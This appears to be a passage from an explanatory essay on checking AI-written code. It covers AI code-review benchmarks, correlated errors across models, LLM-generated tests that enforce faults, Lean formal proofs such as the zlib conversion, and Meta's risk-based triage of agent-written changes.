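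In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers catch problems that human reviewers had noticed. They turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests. A coding agent then revised the code using only the AI reviewer's comments, and a problem counted as caught if its test now passed. Four tools each caught between 20% and 32% of the problems. The standard is strict because a tool that spots the right problem but suggests a different fix can fail. In a sample of 92 of the tools' comments, 84% were useful, so the tools were mostly raising valid points that the human reviewers hadn't.

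Comments take time to read, and some are wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language models tend to criticize correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the aim is to post findings that maximize

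P × (time saved) − (time to verify) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

where P is the probability that the finding is right. Suppose verifying a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A finding about an error that would otherwise escape saves 240 minutes on the first section's figures, so it is worth posting if P is above 8%. A clearer variable name that saves 15 minutes later is worth suggesting only if P is above 80%. A reviewer that keeps its doubts to itself will also miss some real bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

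In Anthropic's code review tool, several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code behaves, to filter out false alarms before anyone sees them, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

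Those figures show that the comments are mostly sound, but not how many bugs the tool misses. Engineers may also ignore a doubtful finding without marking it as incorrect. The tool reported findings on 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and somebody has to assess each one. The tool does not approve changes, so a person still makes that decision.

An automated review costs $15 to $25 on average, and $20 buys 12 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. With the stronger model in the first section's example, two drafts in 100 still contain an error after the human check. If an AI reviewer catches half of those errors, it saves an average of 2.4 minutes per change, worth $4. If a missed error takes up fifty hours instead of five, the saving is about $49. Adding the tool to human review therefore pays for itself only where errors are expensive.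 The tool would save more if it let people read less of the code, but one that catches a third of the bugs can't safely replace a human reviewer.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a team's changes contain 100 errors, and a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each catch 80 of them. If their misses are independent, the AI catches 80% of the 20 errors the human missed, leaving four. If both miss the same 20, the AI catches no additional errors.

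The result can fall between these extremes even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose 70 of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 30 are subtle and each reviewer catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 80 errors overall, but about nine escape both, nearly all of them subtle.

| Overlap between the two reviewers' misses | Errors that escape both | Later cost at five hours each |
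|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 20 hours |
| Subtle errors are harder for both | about 9 | 46 hours |
| Identical | 20 | 100 hours |

The two benchmarks suggest that an AI reviewer is a useful addition to a human one. The bugs used by Pereira and colleagues had all got past whatever human review the projects did, and the best AI reviewers found about a third of them. Zhang and colleagues used problems that people had raised, and the tools found a fifth to a third of those. If AI reviewers mostly found the same problems as people, they should have done much better on the second set. This is weak evidence, because the tools and the kinds of problem differed between the benchmarks.

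AI reviewers tend to miss the same problems. Zhang and colleagues tested four tools that together caught 41.5% of the problems. If the tools' misses had been independent, they would have caught about 69%.

Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Human programmers showed the same pattern in a 1986 experiment with the same specification, so shared errors come partly from the task. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

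Using stronger models may make their errors overlap more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

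Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Ron and colleagues' vote did well against the average version, which is easier to beat than the best one.

A model may still be able to find its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models, both since superseded, write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each solution without running it and submitted a final version.

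| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own errors on a second reading, but when it reviewed programs by Opus 4.7, the stronger model, it broke four times as many as it fixed. A reviewer that only comments would do less harm, since somebody could reject its bad advice. Opus 4.7 alone solved more problems than GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 as its reviewer, at about half the cost. This supports spending money on a better model to write the code before spending it on a reviewer.

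A reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The study is small and some of its records are incomplete. Overall, the research supports a weaker version of the claim about blind spots, that AI reviewers share many of the author's blind spots but catch enough errors to be worth running.

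### Tests written from faulty code

An agent that writes a test by reading the code may copy a mistake in the code into the test's expected answer. Suppose the online shop's code refunds $100 for an item that cost $100 plus $8 tax. The agent may set the expected refund at $100. The test then passes, and it looks as if somebody decided that the shop keeps the tax.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a language model treat faulty code as correct. They inserted faults into 145 past pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave the model the original code and the faulty changed code, but not the correct version, and had it write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the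 tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

Common test generators would do even worse, because they keep only tests that pass on the code being tested and so discard those that reveal the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still enforced their fault. A developer who eventually corrects the refund will see a test fail and have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong, so here automation has added to the work left to people.

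A team can avoid much of this by taking expected answers from the request rather than the code. A person who knows the shop could check a table of ten orders and their expected refunds in a few minutes, without reading any code. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) warns that answers a model takes from its own general knowledge can be wrong with no sign of the error. A model that misread the request is also likely to repeat the misreading in its tests.

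### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. Lean is a programming language that also checks proofs. A developer states a property of a program as a theorem, called the specification, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has that property. Lean's small kernel then checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. An invalid proof fails this check however persuasive it is, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. For properties that someone can state exactly, this comes close to the reliable test of correctness that AI-written code otherwise lacks.

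In a project presented by Lean (2026), an AI converted the widely used compression library zlib from the language C to Lean, then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The conversion took about a week and the proof runs to 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026). A reviewer can trust the result without reading the proof and concentrate on the theorem, which is a few lines long.

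But the reviewer does have to read the theorem carefully. This one applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit missing from the plain-language requirement. It also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a program that returned the data unchanged would satisfy the round-trip requirement. Lean can't detect such gaps because, according to lecture notes from MIT, it checks whether a proof establishes the stated proposition, not whether anyone meant to prove that proposition. A proof about the shop's refunds, like a test, wouldn't cover a shipping refund that nobody had specified.

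Judgement seems harder to automate when there is no clear test of the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals, and the best model matched experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

A proof also depends on the software around it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports running the zlib conversion 105 million times on generated inputs. No memory errors turned up in the application code. Two other bugs did, both outside the proof's coverage. One was in a part that had no specification, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

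The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that made Lean accept an invalid proof of that theorem. Developers have written several independent versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, so a team can check an important proof with more than one.

AI has made large verified software projects much faster. In February 2026, the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* noted that AI agents had built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks but could not yet prove it correct. By November, *CompCert4Lean* reported that coding agents working in parallel had moved CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, into Lean in six weeks. Moving an existing proof is easier than inventing one, but the result is still a large piece of verified software.

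In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of an existing program and prove that it behaves identically. The old program serves as the specification, which avoids much of the difficulty of writing one. The same approach could help when AI reorganizes code, a change few reviewers would accept just because it passes tests. However, it would preserve the old program's bugs, and it can't help with new features.

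### Choosing what a person reads

Triage accepts that automatic checks are imperfect and reserves human attention for the changes that need it most. In the terms of the first section's formula, a person should read a change if

p × d × (L − c) > r

The left side is the average time that reading saves, which is the chance that the change is wrong (p) times the share of errors that reading catches (d) times the time saved by repairing an error before release instead of after it. The right side is the time reading takes. With the first section's check and repair times, reading does not save time overall if an escaped error takes up only 75 minutes, even when the change is certain to be wrong. A triage system has to estimate p and L for each change, which is different from predicting how much discussion a pull request will attract.

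Meta's system, which Adams and colleagues describe, puts most agent-written changes through three filters, and a change has to pass them all.

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and any source of changes without a good safety record. A set of standard instructions for Meta's coding agent, for example, must have gone 60 days without causing an incident.
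2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes continue.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

The system merges an approved change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Changes that fail a filter go to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for changes written by people, of which only the safest 5% are eligible.

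The risk score largely determines how changes are sorted. To illustrate its purpose, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would be about 13 times as likely as the others to cause an incident, but the unflagged ones would still cause 40% of incidents.

The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Their low rates of incidents and reverts partly reflect how the system selects them, so a better question is whether human readers would have prevented the incidents that did occur. A terse footnote seems to say that Meta's experts examined them and concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any. Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without reporting more harm, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.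 (The paper's claim that changes closed "over 330%" faster can't be right as a reduction in time, but a 35% fall in median review time is plausible.)

A team could have people read a random sample of the changes its system approved, to find errors that caused no incident or revert. The sample would also show whether the AI reviewer keeps accepting the same kind of mistake.

Triage probably reduces review time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of changes people review, because it removes the easy ones. If a system approves the 40% of a team's changes that used to take three minutes each to review, and leaves people the 60% that take 20 minutes each, total review time falls by about 9%.
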